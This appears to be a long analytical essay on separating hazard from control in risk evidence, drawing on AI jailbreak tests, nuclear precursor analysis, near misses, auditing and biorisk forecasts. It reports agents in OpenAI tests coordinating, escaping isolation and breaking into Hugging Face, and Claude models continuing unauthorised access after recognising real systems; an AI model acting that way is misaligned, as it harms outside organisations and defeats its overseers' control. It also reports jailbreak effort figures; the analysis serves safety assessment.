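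### How the effort has changed

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares how well the safeguards of two leading AI systems, released six months apart, held up against requests for help with biological weapons. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for the later one.

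The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an improvement "between model generations". That wording suggests a model and its successor, but AISI itself describes them only as two leading systems and does not name their developers. Some of the difference may therefore reflect who developed each system rather than progress over time.

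Luck also affects how long a search takes. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour, a single search that ends after seven hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average of anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. AISI's account of the attacks is more persuasive than the ratio because the earlier system had a weakness that was already public, whereas the later one required the expert to develop a new attack.

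The effort needed to bypass safeguards varies with the developer and the type of request. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, the head of AISI's red team, gives figures for different kinds of harmful request. FAR.AI's tests in July 2026 compared four developers' models.

| Tests | What the testers tried to defeat | Effort needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, 2024–25 | Earlier system, biological misuse | 10 minutes |
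| | Later system, biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| Davies | Biological misuse | 5 hours |
| | Other harmful content | 10 minutes |
| AISI, reported by The Indian Express, 2026 | OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time, hacking | About 6 hours |
| *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, July 2026 | xAI's Grok 4.5 | About $58 |
| | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | About $278 |
| | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | No universal jailbreak found for $14,200 |

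These figures do not form a trend, because the tests covered different models and requests. The six-hour result may mean that safeguards against hacking have begun to catch up with those against biological misuse, but a single result on one company's model is weak evidence. AISI had not published a second edition of its trends report by November 2026, so the 40-fold comparison has no official update.

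The differences between developers are clearer, since FAR.AI ran the same attacks on all four models. In its release, FAR.AI puts the cost of defeating the two strongest models above $14,200, which slightly overstates the result. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, an unsuccessful search that cost $14,200 is compatible with an average cost of about a third of that, $4,700, which is still about 80 times the cost for Grok. FAR.AI used only publicly documented kinds of attack and calls its standard a floor, so a tester with new methods might do better. By the time of the trends report, AISI's experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested, and the answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of an equally capable model with no safeguards.

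The trends report attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. Models with published weights are much easier to attack (about 15 times, according to Davies) because users can train away the refusals and switch off any separate monitoring.

### Why the results go out of date

An AI safeguard can fail for many attackers on the same day, whereas mechanical devices tend to wear out at a fairly steady rate. The first person to find a universal jailbreak may spend seven hours on it, but if they publish it, everyone else needs only the time it takes to copy it. AISI's ten-minute result came from a case where the weakness was already public.

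The proof-test formula gives a rough idea of how often developers need to check for jailbreaks. Suppose people publish four universal jailbreaks for a model each year, and the developer searches for them once a month and immediately fixes any it finds. Each jailbreak works for half a month on average, so the model is exposed for about two months of the year. Searching daily reduces this to about two days. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours and pays people to report jailbreaks. These measures don't help with jailbreaks that attackers keep secret, or with published weights, which the developer cannot recall and fix.

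Attack methods also improve. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Estimates based on the hours experts needed in 2025 may therefore overstate the effort needed now. Clymer and colleagues add that the number of attackers can grow after release, so they want the red team to keep working as long as the model is in use.

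The safeguards may also change, because a developer may release a different configuration from the one it tested, or update it later under the same name. OpenAI notes in Astra's system card that its figures for older models may come from later versions and differ from those it published at launch. The card's jailbreak tests also cover the model without the classifiers that OpenAI uses in its products. The results therefore understate how well the whole system resists jailbreaks, but a test with an unusually strict classifier would overstate it. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues require the tested safeguards to be no stronger than the deployed ones.

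Nuclear sites have a similar problem with the fences, alarms and guards that protect them against theft and sabotage. The NRC requires operators to run a testing and maintenance programme that promptly finds and corrects defects for as long as the site needs the protection, so passing a single inspection before opening is not enough.

### Existence, design and operation

Evidence about a control may show that it exists, that its design is good enough to stop the danger, or that it works in daily use. Auditors draw the same distinction when they examine a company's internal checks. A developer's description of a classifier is evidence that the classifier exists. If expert testers cannot get past the classifier before release, that supports its design. To show that it works in daily use, the developer needs records from the live system, such as how much traffic it scanned and how it performed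 in unannounced tests.

Tests of a safeguard's design can miss large failures in its operation. Suppose a classifier stops 99% of attacks in testing, but a software error lets 5% of live requests bypass it. The share of attacks that get through is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%, six times the 1% measured in testing. More tests of the classifier on its own would never reveal the error. AISI has found that some systems with safeguards against a category of misuse answered certain harmful requests in that category without a jailbreak, so users needed no skill to get past the safeguards.

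Under AISI's principles, a developer should provide all three kinds of evidence. It lists its safeguards, including "maintenance safeguards" that keep the others effective over time. It then documents how well the safeguards withstand attack and sets a schedule for testing them again. The final decision depends on both the test results and the plan for repeating the tests, so excellent results without such a plan would not meet the standard.

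Chambers found the same gap between documents and practice in the fuel depot studies. Some assessors worked entirely from their desks and lacked information about how operators did their jobs. A written procedure for checking tank levels shows what an operator should do, but the regulator also wanted records of how well the checks had worked.

### What a good score leaves out

Suppose two AI models each refuse 3,000 representative requests for help with a dangerous project. For both, the 95% upper bound on q, the probability that such a request gets past the safeguards, is 1 in 1,000. Without safeguards, one would give useless advice, while the other could guide a novice through the project. The safeguard test gives them the same score because it doesn't measure how much help they could provide without safeguards.

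An assessor also cannot infer a model's resistance to attack from its capability, or the reverse. The AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack in a public competition, and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI also cautions that a model that is willing to answer a harmful request may not pose a risk, because the answer may be wrong or too technical for a novice to use.

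The number of attacks a developer detects is just as ambiguous. If the developer logs 20 attacks in a month, its detector may have caught every attempt or only 1% of 2,000. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that misuse risk comes partly from attackers' motives, resources and constraints, which the developer does not control.

In Clymer and colleagues' example, the classifiers that block harmful requests also log them, so an attack that gets past the classifiers isn't logged. The developer would therefore see an empty log whether nobody attacked or every attack succeeded.

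One way to estimate how many attacks the log misses is to send test attacks through the live system without warning the people who monitor it. If the log records 40 out of 100 test attacks, the detection rate is about 40%, so 20 real attacks in the log would imply about 50 in total. With only 100 test attacks, the plausible range for that total is about 40 to 66. This range assumes that real attacks are as easy to detect as the test attacks. Skilled attackers will try to make theirs harder to detect, so the true number could be higher.

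## What accidents, near misses and quiet years show

Because tests only imitate real use, assessors also study what has happened in operation. They cannot separate hazard from control using accident counts alone, so good records also include the dangerous situations that the controls dealt with.

### Two sets of indicators for one reactor

The NRC uses its inspections and performance indicators reported by the operator to judge a nuclear plant. It groups these under seven "cornerstones". The "initiating events" cornerstone corresponds closely to hazard, and "mitigating systems" corresponds closely to control. Mitigating systems, such as emergency power and heat removal equipment, are meant to prevent damage to the reactor core after an initiating event.

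In 2009 the NRC had three indicators of initiating events: unplanned scrams, unplanned changes in power, and scrams with complications. The NRC inspection manual lists six indicators for mitigating systems. The regulator can therefore see when a plant does well on one set and badly on the other.

The count of complicated scrams is less clear-cut than the other two. A plant with one complicated scram out of eight gets the same score as a plant with one out of two. The first plant probably has too many demands, while the second may have poor equipment. Comparing the count with the total number of scrams helps to distinguish them, but with so few events the difference could easily be due to chance.

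According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, the NRC set the first threshold for each indicator at a level that 95% of reactors had met in the past, and based the higher thresholds largely on risk. A plant that crosses the first threshold is therefore unusual among its peers but not necessarily dangerous.

### How close an event came to core damage

Indicators count events but don't show how serious each one was. The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme does this by estimating how likely core damage was, given that a particular event had happened. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) dates the programme to the summer of 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The programme's first major report, in 1982, covered events going back to 1969.

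NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two measures. The first is the conditional core damage probability, which suits events that place a demand on the safety systems. If a plant loses its grid connection, the analyst treats the loss as certain and calculates the chance that the remaining protections fail. This is an estimate of q for that plant on that day. Suppose two emergency generators each fail one time in 50, for unrelated reasons, and either can keep the reactor cool. The chance of losing both is 1 in 2,500. If one is already out for repair when the grid fails, the chance is 1 in 50, so the event is 50 times as dangerous even if the outcome is the same.

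The second measure is for equipment that someone found broken when no accident was under way. Here the analyst assumes the usual rate of demands and calculates how much the fault added to the chance of core damage while it lasted. In a simplified form,

increase = h × T × (q₁ − q₀)

where T is the length of time in years, q₀ is the usual probability that the controls fail on demand, and q₁ is that probability with the fault.

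On 5 October 2024, a relief valve at South Texas Project Unit 1 failed to open when operators used the control-room switch. The valve releases pressure from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor was at zero power. Hunter (2025), in *Final ASP Analysis*, estimated the increase in the probability of core damage at 3 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1 in 330,000.

That figure comes from a model of the plant, but round numbers show how a similar one can arise. If demands that might need the valve came once in ten years, the valve was broken for six months, and its loss raised q by 6 in 100,000, the increase would be 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.00006, or 3 × 10⁻⁶. If staff had found the same fault after a week, the increase would have been about 1 in 9 million. The result depends on the hazard, the strength of the other controls and how quickly people notice a fault, so a low figure alone does not show which of these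 made it low.

The NRC calls a precursor significant if the probability of core damage, or the increase in that probability, is at least 1 in 1,000. The South Texas event was at less than 1/300 of that threshold. An older NRC annual report counted 138 precursors in ten years and dated the last significant one to 2002, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Acid from the cooling water had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Counting scrams could not have revealed the corrosion, because it did not shut the reactor down.

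Most reported events are much less serious. The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) covers 165 event reports from 2024. Initial screening removed 141, and analysts examined the other 24 as potential precursors. This gives the regulator far more to learn from than a count of meltdowns, which was zero. However, while the event is observed, the probability attached to it comes from a model. If the model leaves out a way two systems can fail together, every event that depends on those systems will look safer than it was.

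### Whether a near miss is good or bad news

A near miss is an event in which a dangerous sequence began but serious harm did not follow. It should raise an assessor's estimate of the hazard, because the controls were needed, as well as their confidence in the controls, because some barrier held. The net effect on the risk estimate depends on which of the two the assessor knew less about.

Suppose an assessor has records of one demand in 100 years, and of one control failure in ten demands on similar equipment. The estimated accident rate is 1/100 × 1/10, or one in 1,000 years. A demand occurs the following year, and the controls hold. There have now been two demands in 101 years and one failure in 11 demands. The estimated demand rate has nearly doubled, while the estimated probability of control failure has fallen only from 10% to about 9%, so the estimated accident rate rises to about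 one in 560 years.

The same event could also lower the estimate. If long records from the electricity grid had already established how often demands occur, one more demand would hardly change h. The success would still reduce q to 9%, so the estimated risk would fall by about a tenth.

This calculation counts every success equally, but a near miss stopped by the first of four barriers is more reassuring than one stopped only by the last. The precursor programme accounts for this by calculating how much protection was left.

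### Perrow and Sagan against the high-reliability theorists

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. He meant systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresees and where trouble spreads too fast for anyone to step in. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

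A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that constantly handle dangerous situations but have few disasters, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. They attributed this record to backup systems, constant training, a willingness to let junior staff stop an operation, and close attention to small errors. On this view, a near miss is often an accident that these safeguards prevented.

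Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two views on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). This was a hard case for Perrow's theory, since no weapon had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion. One of Sagan's examples comes from the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and raised the alarm for sabotage. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault turned this alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and signalled to the pilots to stop.

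A high-reliability theorist could point out that people checked the alarm and that the fighters stayed on the ground. Sagan gave more weight to the fact that the alarm system, which was a control, had created the danger, and that a man in a car had ended it. Because the rescue was improvised, it is weak evidence that the next false alarm would also end safely.

Near misses at power plants are evidence of whether organisations learn. In September 1977 a relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. They found the fault after about 20 minutes. The reactor was at only 9% power and was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer warned that operators elsewhere might make the same mistake, but the warning did not reach them. In March 1979 a similar sequence began at Three Mile Island, where the reactor was at 97% power.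 The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and part of the core melted.

La Porte replied to Sagan in 1994 that his group had never claimed good organisation could rule out accidents. This narrows the dispute to how low people can keep q and for how long, since both sides accept that demands are frequent in these systems.

Years without a disaster cannot settle the disagreement between Perrow and the high-reliability theorists, but a record of how many barriers each event passed would help. Suppose a system has three barriers that each fail one time in ten, for unrelated reasons. Of 1,000 events that test the first barrier, about 100 should pass it, 10 should pass the first two, and one should pass all three and cause an accident. If investigators found that 40 events had passed the first two, the barriers would probably share a weakness, as Perrow would expect. A number close to 10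 would favour the high-reliability theorists.

Evidence that planned barriers stopped these events, and that similar events became rarer after an investigation, would support the claim that the system works. Improvised rescues and repeats, as with the two relief valves, would support Sagan instead.

Evidence from near misses depends on honest reporting, and Sagan argued that organisations have strong reasons to play down near misses. So a rise in reports may mean that staff have become either more careless or more candid. Comparing the reports with automatic logs from the same equipment would show roughly what share of events people report.

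### Why quiet years are weak evidence

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini worked out how little a record without failures can prove. They asked how long such a run was likely to continue, whereas the 3/n rule uses the run to put an upper limit on the failure rate.

Suppose a system has worked for t₀ hours without failing, and nobody had any reason beforehand to favour one failure rate λ over another. The probability density for λ is then t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving a further t hours at a given λ is e^(−λt), and averaging this over all values of λ gives

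P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If the period ahead (t) is as long as the clean record so far (t₀), the probability that it will also be clean is one half. Ten clean years therefore give even odds of another ten, and 99% confidence in the next ten would require 990 clean years.

Some aircraft software has to meet a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would need about 270 years to log that many hours. Even if they did so without a failure, there would be only a 50% chance of a second billion hours without one. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who claims such a low rate must rely mostly on other evidence, such as an analysis of the design. That evidence would have to be extremely strong, because the failure-free record adds so little.

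A period without accidents is evidence only about the product hq, where h is the rate at which controls are needed and q is the probability that they fail when needed. Ten accident-free years in which the controls were needed only twice are compatible with controls that fail more than three times in four.

When people guard most carefully against the hazards they consider most dangerous, those hazards can cause so few accidents that they appear safer than lesser ones. Medical researchers call this the treatment paradox. High-risk patients get more treatment, the treatment works, and they then look like low-risk patients in the data.

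In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou, Gehrke and colleagues used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom died, to predict who was at most risk. In these records, patients with asthma were less likely to die than the others. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care.

Suppose that 20% of the asthma patients would have died with ordinary care and that intensive care cut this to 8%. A model trained on the records would correctly predict an 8% death rate as long as the hospital kept treating them the same way. If the hospital used that prediction to decide who could go home, the rate would rise to 20% or more. The 8% is the residual risk after intensive care, but to decide who should receive intensive care, the hospital needs to know the risk without it.

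A safety regulator could make the same mistake by cutting inspections at the sites with the fewest accidents. Some of those sites may have few accidents because the inspections work. Recording the treatment along with the outcome helps, but if every asthma patient received intensive care, a hospital cannot learn from its records what would happen without it. For that, researchers need some variation in treatment or evidence from outside the records.

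### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for a smaller part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated separately from OpenAI. Their three investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

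The findings are easier to use once sorted into those about the agents and those about the precautions around them.

| Finding | Concerns | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack | What the agents tended and were able to do | Wijk and colleagues |
| Agents realised that the attack was outside their task, and most joined anyway | What the agents tended to do | Wijk and colleagues |
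| 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198, out of 898, that no model had ever solved | What the agents tended to do | OpenAI |
| Agents found and used software flaws that nobody had known about | What the agents were able to do | OpenAI |
| The test environment did not keep agents apart or off the internet | Isolation | OpenAI |
| A team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders of the July response did not grasp its significance | Monitoring and response | OpenAI |
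| An alert on 27 June led staff to the test, and they decided not to stop it | Response | OpenAI |
| Monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on these tests | Monitoring | OpenAI |

The hazard evidence in this case is more independent than the control evidence. OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed to leave the effectiveness of safeguards out of the METR and Redwood study, so the findings about isolation and monitoring come from OpenAI alone. The study is also limited because OpenAI could remove non-public information from it, and because the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they considered less reliable than human researchers.

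On the hazard side, one agent's behaviour would have been a poor guide to the behaviour of many. Only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched ever used the message board, but more than 90% of the 533 already active there when the attack began soon joined the attack. One agent's discovery could spread to hundreds of others within hours, and together they reached milestones that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent probably could not have. A test of agents working alone could have missed most of this.

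The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but accounted for nearly all of the discussion. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part. Impossible tasks and very long runs may be rarer in ordinary use, which would lower h there. But they would still occur, since customers also ask for things that cannot be done.

One of OpenAI's results could easily be mistaken for evidence about the hazard. In tests after the incident, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions when OpenAI used the instructions and supporting software from its products. If those count as safeguards, the result is evidence about control, and the models' tendency without them is unchanged.

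On the control side, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. Staff fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The agents then found another way out and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

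An analyst from the NRC's precursor programme would have treated the discovery on 5 July as a serious near miss. Repairing the service fixed one failure of isolation, but the event was also evidence that the agents would look for such weaknesses and could exploit them. The agents still had that tendency when the tests restarted.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than a result on new cases, because OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitors' ability to spot this sort of behaviour. The alert on 27 June also shows that detection is only part of the control. OpenAI has since told staff who receive the most severe alerts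 to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar behaviour in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

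Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests had left the connection open, so the models had no isolation to defeat. The breaches are therefore clear evidence of a failed control, but little evidence of whether Claude could have broken out of a properly sealed environment. The techniques were also basic, unlike those in the OpenAI case.

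The runs are more informative about what the models did once they had signs that the targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. An unreleased model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

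Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. That fits the start of each run, when the models had good reason to treat everything they met as part of the exercise, but it fits the later part of the Opus 4.7 runs less well. Anthropic also notes that the newest model behaved best, but warns against drawing much of a conclusion from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

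The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, is less reassuring than it sounds because the total counts every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In most of those runs, it may never have come across a real organisation's systems. Measuring the models' tendencies would require the number of runs in which it did, including those in which it left the systems alone.

The incidents also show how a quiet period can mislead. The earliest happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, within two days of starting to look. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed either. Until then, Anthropic's record for these tests contained no known breaches because nobody had checked for them.

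METR wants AI companies to search for such events routinely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers. The NRC's programme similarly screens every event report and analyses the few that matter most. An AI log would also need to record how many runs each company searched and how thoroughly. Otherwise, a company that searched more runs or searched them more thoroughly would appear to have more dangerous models.

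## How auditors, experts and the public judge hazard and control

An auditor, a forecaster or a worried neighbour still has to interpret test results and incident logs to judge how dangerous something would be without its controls and how much the controls help. Many risk managers think the first judgement is impossible and that there is no point in trying to make it.

### The case against "inherent risk"

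Risk managers use the auditors' term "inherent risk" for the risk without controls. Paladin Risk's *The Inherent Risk Fallacy*, an article by a risk practitioner, opens by quoting Todd Perkins, who calls the concept "impossible to measure or even define". The article's example is a council official who behaves corruptly when approving building applications. Staff at a risk workshop imagine the council with no checks. They rate corruption as possible or likely, with major or severe consequences, which makes the inherent risk high. Then they consider the existing checks, lower the likelihood to "unlikely", usually without evidence, and arrive at a medium risk.

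When a risk is rated high before controls and medium after them, the difference between the ratings is a guess, because both ratings are guesses. Paladin Risk reports that workshop participants, when asked how they know that a control is effective, answer that nothing has happened, which may only mean that they have been lucky. It would drop inherent risk (the rating before controls) and keep two figures, the current level of risk, with evidence that each control works, and the level the organisation wants to reach.

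ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, also leaves out the term "inherent risk". Causal Capital, a blog on risk analysis, quotes a comment from the standard's working group: "we avoided inherent risk like the plague". The group decided to evaluate the existing risk with existing controls in place.

Paladin Risk is right that evidence about a control should come from measuring the control, not from subtracting one guess from another. But anyone who knows the current risk and how well the controls work can calculate the hazard without having to imagine a world without controls. If one corrupt approval a year gets through, and the checks stop nine attempts in ten, there must be about ten attempts a year. Causal Capital makes the same reply with an example about fraudulent sales. If a control catches half of them and has caught two, there were probably four.

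This calculation is sensitive to errors in its inputs. If the council's checks actually stop 99 attempts in 100, one corrupt approval implies 100 attempts. Causal Capital adds that a control may flag honest sales by mistake, and that its accuracy may change with the volume of sales. Checks also deter people, so ten attempts a year might become 30 if officials knew the checks had been removed.

Where records are too thin for the calculation, an assessor can still make the question answerable by specifying which controls to assume are absent. Perkins objects to removing "all hard controls, soft controls or mitigations", which, taken literally, means imagining a council with no courts, no newspapers and perhaps no honest staff. Auditors remove far fewer controls. AUASB's *Risk Assessments and Internal Controls*, an older Australian auditing standard, defines inherent risk by "assuming there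 were no related internal controls", which removes only the company's own checks on the account in question.

For the council, the question could be how often officials would approve applications corruptly if nobody had to countersign them and everything else stayed the same. Evidence could come from councils without this rule, or from the same council's records before it introduced the rule. The answer depends on the baseline, meaning which controls are assumed to be absent. Removing the countersignature might raise the figure from one corrupt approval a year to ten, and removing a public register of officials' interests as well might raise it to 40. Both figures could be right, but someone who read only "inherent risk: high" in a report would not know which baseline applied.

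It is harder to accept Paladin Risk's claim that people need only the current risk and the target. The two plants both had a current risk of one expected accident in 10,000 years, but neglected maintenance made only one of them more dangerous.

### What auditors do in practice

Auditing standards require auditors to assess inherent risk as if there were no controls, so auditors' habits are a fair test of whether trained people can do this. Miller, Cipriano and Ramsay (2012), in *Do auditors assess inherent risk as if there are no controls?*, surveyed and interviewed practising auditors. When rating inherent risk, the auditors appeared to presume that controls would work to some extent. They might also raise their combined rating of inherent and control risk when they found weak controls.

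Under the standards, weak controls should never raise that rating, because an auditor who starts by assuming no controls has already allowed for the worst. Good controls can then lower it. An auditor who raises the rating after finding a weakness must have started by assuming that some controls were in place.

Suppose there is a 40% chance of a serious error in a company's stock figures before any checks. The auditor assumes that ordinary checks would catch half of such errors and records an inherent risk of 20%. If the checks work as assumed, 20% is the correct combined risk, but an auditor who credits the checks again will halve it to 10%. If the checks don't exist, the correct figure is 40%. An auditor who then raises the rating to 40% breaks the rule but gets the right answer, while one who follows the rule and leaves it at 20% understates the risk by half.

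Miller and colleagues warn mainly that ratings that are too low could make the audit less effective. They suggest that the standards may have contributed, because the accompanying guidance suggests combining inherent and control risk in one rating. Their sample was small and they looked at only a few risk factors, so the study is evidence that some auditors presume working controls, but it doesn't establish how many do. It gives the sceptics some support, because even people with a written definition in front of them seem to assume the conditions they are used to, in which most companies have some checks.

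### What experts forecast about AI and epidemics

Experts on catastrophic risk have a harder task than auditors because they have few past cases to check their judgement against. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a study of how large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The institute recruited 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, 27 of whom reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work, and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. According to TIME, the survey took place between December 2024 and February 2025.

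Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then made new estimates assuming that AI had reached each of 13 levels of ability, and for some of these levels they also assumed that certain safeguards were in place.

| What the experts assumed | Median forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments | 1.5% |
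| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same ability, with safeguards on AI models and on the sale of synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row include keeping the weights of the most advanced models private and protecting the models against jailbreaks. Major economies would also require companies that make custom DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The superforecasters' answers to the capability questions were similar to the experts'.

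The 0.3% estimate already includes whatever AI progress and protection each expert expected by 2028, so it is not the risk without AI. The 1.25% estimate assumes a capability but does not explicitly assume that every other safeguard is missing, so it may not isolate the hazard AI creates. Subtracting the estimates would suggest that AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk and that safeguards remove 0.85 of them, or about nine-tenths, but neither result is reliable, and the 0.4% estimate is not necessarily the residual risk.

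Screening DNA orders would also stop some people who never use AI, so it might lower the original 0.3% baseline as well. If the baseline fell to 0.2%, AI would account for the other 0.2 points of the remaining 0.4% risk. Subtracting the original baseline instead would attribute only 0.1 points to AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, found that one of the imagined capabilities already existed. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test. Most participants had expected this to happen after 2030. Taken literally, their forecasts implied that the annual risk was now rising toward 1.5%, and TIME reported that human-caused pandemics could be five times more likely than a year earlier.

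A later survey by the institute gives a rough check on that conclusion. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists some months after the o3 result. The median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, although the question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. If the troubleshooting test mattered as much as the earlier experts had said, one would expect a figure closer to 1.5%.

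The two panels had different members, so comparing them does not show that anyone changed their mind. The later forecasters may have expected better safeguards, or they may have thought less of the test once a model had passed it. TIME reports that the institute planned to question the original experts again, which would better show whether they raised their forecasts as they had said they would.

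The later panel's forecasts varied widely. A quarter were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, so the middle half covered a 200-fold range. The 2025 study's fivefold increase is small by comparison. But people who disagree about the level of a risk may still agree about what would raise it, and the institute's questions are probably better at revealing that agreement than agreement about the level.

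### When the laboratory results came in

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' trial, which tested novices in a biology laboratory. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters were the most accurate, with median predictions of 8% and 16%, and virologists were the least accurate, with 30% and 40%. The groups of forecasters were small, so this ranking is suggestive at best.

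After three months, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This change was modest given how badly most of them had mispredicted the result, but reasonable given the trial's limits.

The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. Their median outbreak forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If part of the risk comes from people held back mainly by laboratory skill, a fivefold improvement would multiply that part by five and leave the rest unchanged. Calling that share x,

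5x + (1 − x) = 0.7 / 0.3

which gives x = 1/3. The median forecaster therefore answered roughly as if a third of the risk depended on this skill. That is plausible, since the survey's definition of a human-caused outbreak included accidental leaks from laboratories, which have little to do with how well novices can follow a protocol. It is only a rough reading, because the median forecaster on one question need not be the median forecaster on the next.

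Forecasters can instead break an estimate into parts, so that a reader who doubts the total can see which step to dispute. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enables an extra ten in every 100 science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack. The increase is equivalent to 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and reached similar medians, all with high uncertainty.

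### Why a conditional forecast is not a measured effect

A forecast of what will happen if governments adopt a safeguard differs from a forecast of the safeguard's effect. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* illustrates the difference with an election. Someone might correctly predict that the economy will do badly if the Democrats win, because a bad economy makes voters turn against a Republican president. The forecast would be accurate even if a Democratic victory did the economy no harm.

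Safeguards raise the same difficulty, because governments are more likely to adopt them when the danger looks serious. Suppose the annual risk without safeguards is 2% in half of possible futures and 0.2% in the other half, and safeguards would halve the risk in both. Suppose also that governments adopt them in 90% of the dangerous futures and 10% of the mild ones. The average risk is then 0.91% in futures with safeguards and 0.38% in futures without. A perfect forecaster would therefore report more than twice as much risk in futures with safeguards, even though safeguards halve the risk wherever they are adopted.

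The bias can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. A government that requires DNA screening may be competent in other respects, such as detecting outbreaks early, and a forecaster who factors in that competence will credit screening with some of its benefit. In the epidemic study, the experts compared futures with the same AI capability, with and without the safeguards. That removes an important source of error, but the futures might still differ in how alarmed people are or how well they are governed.

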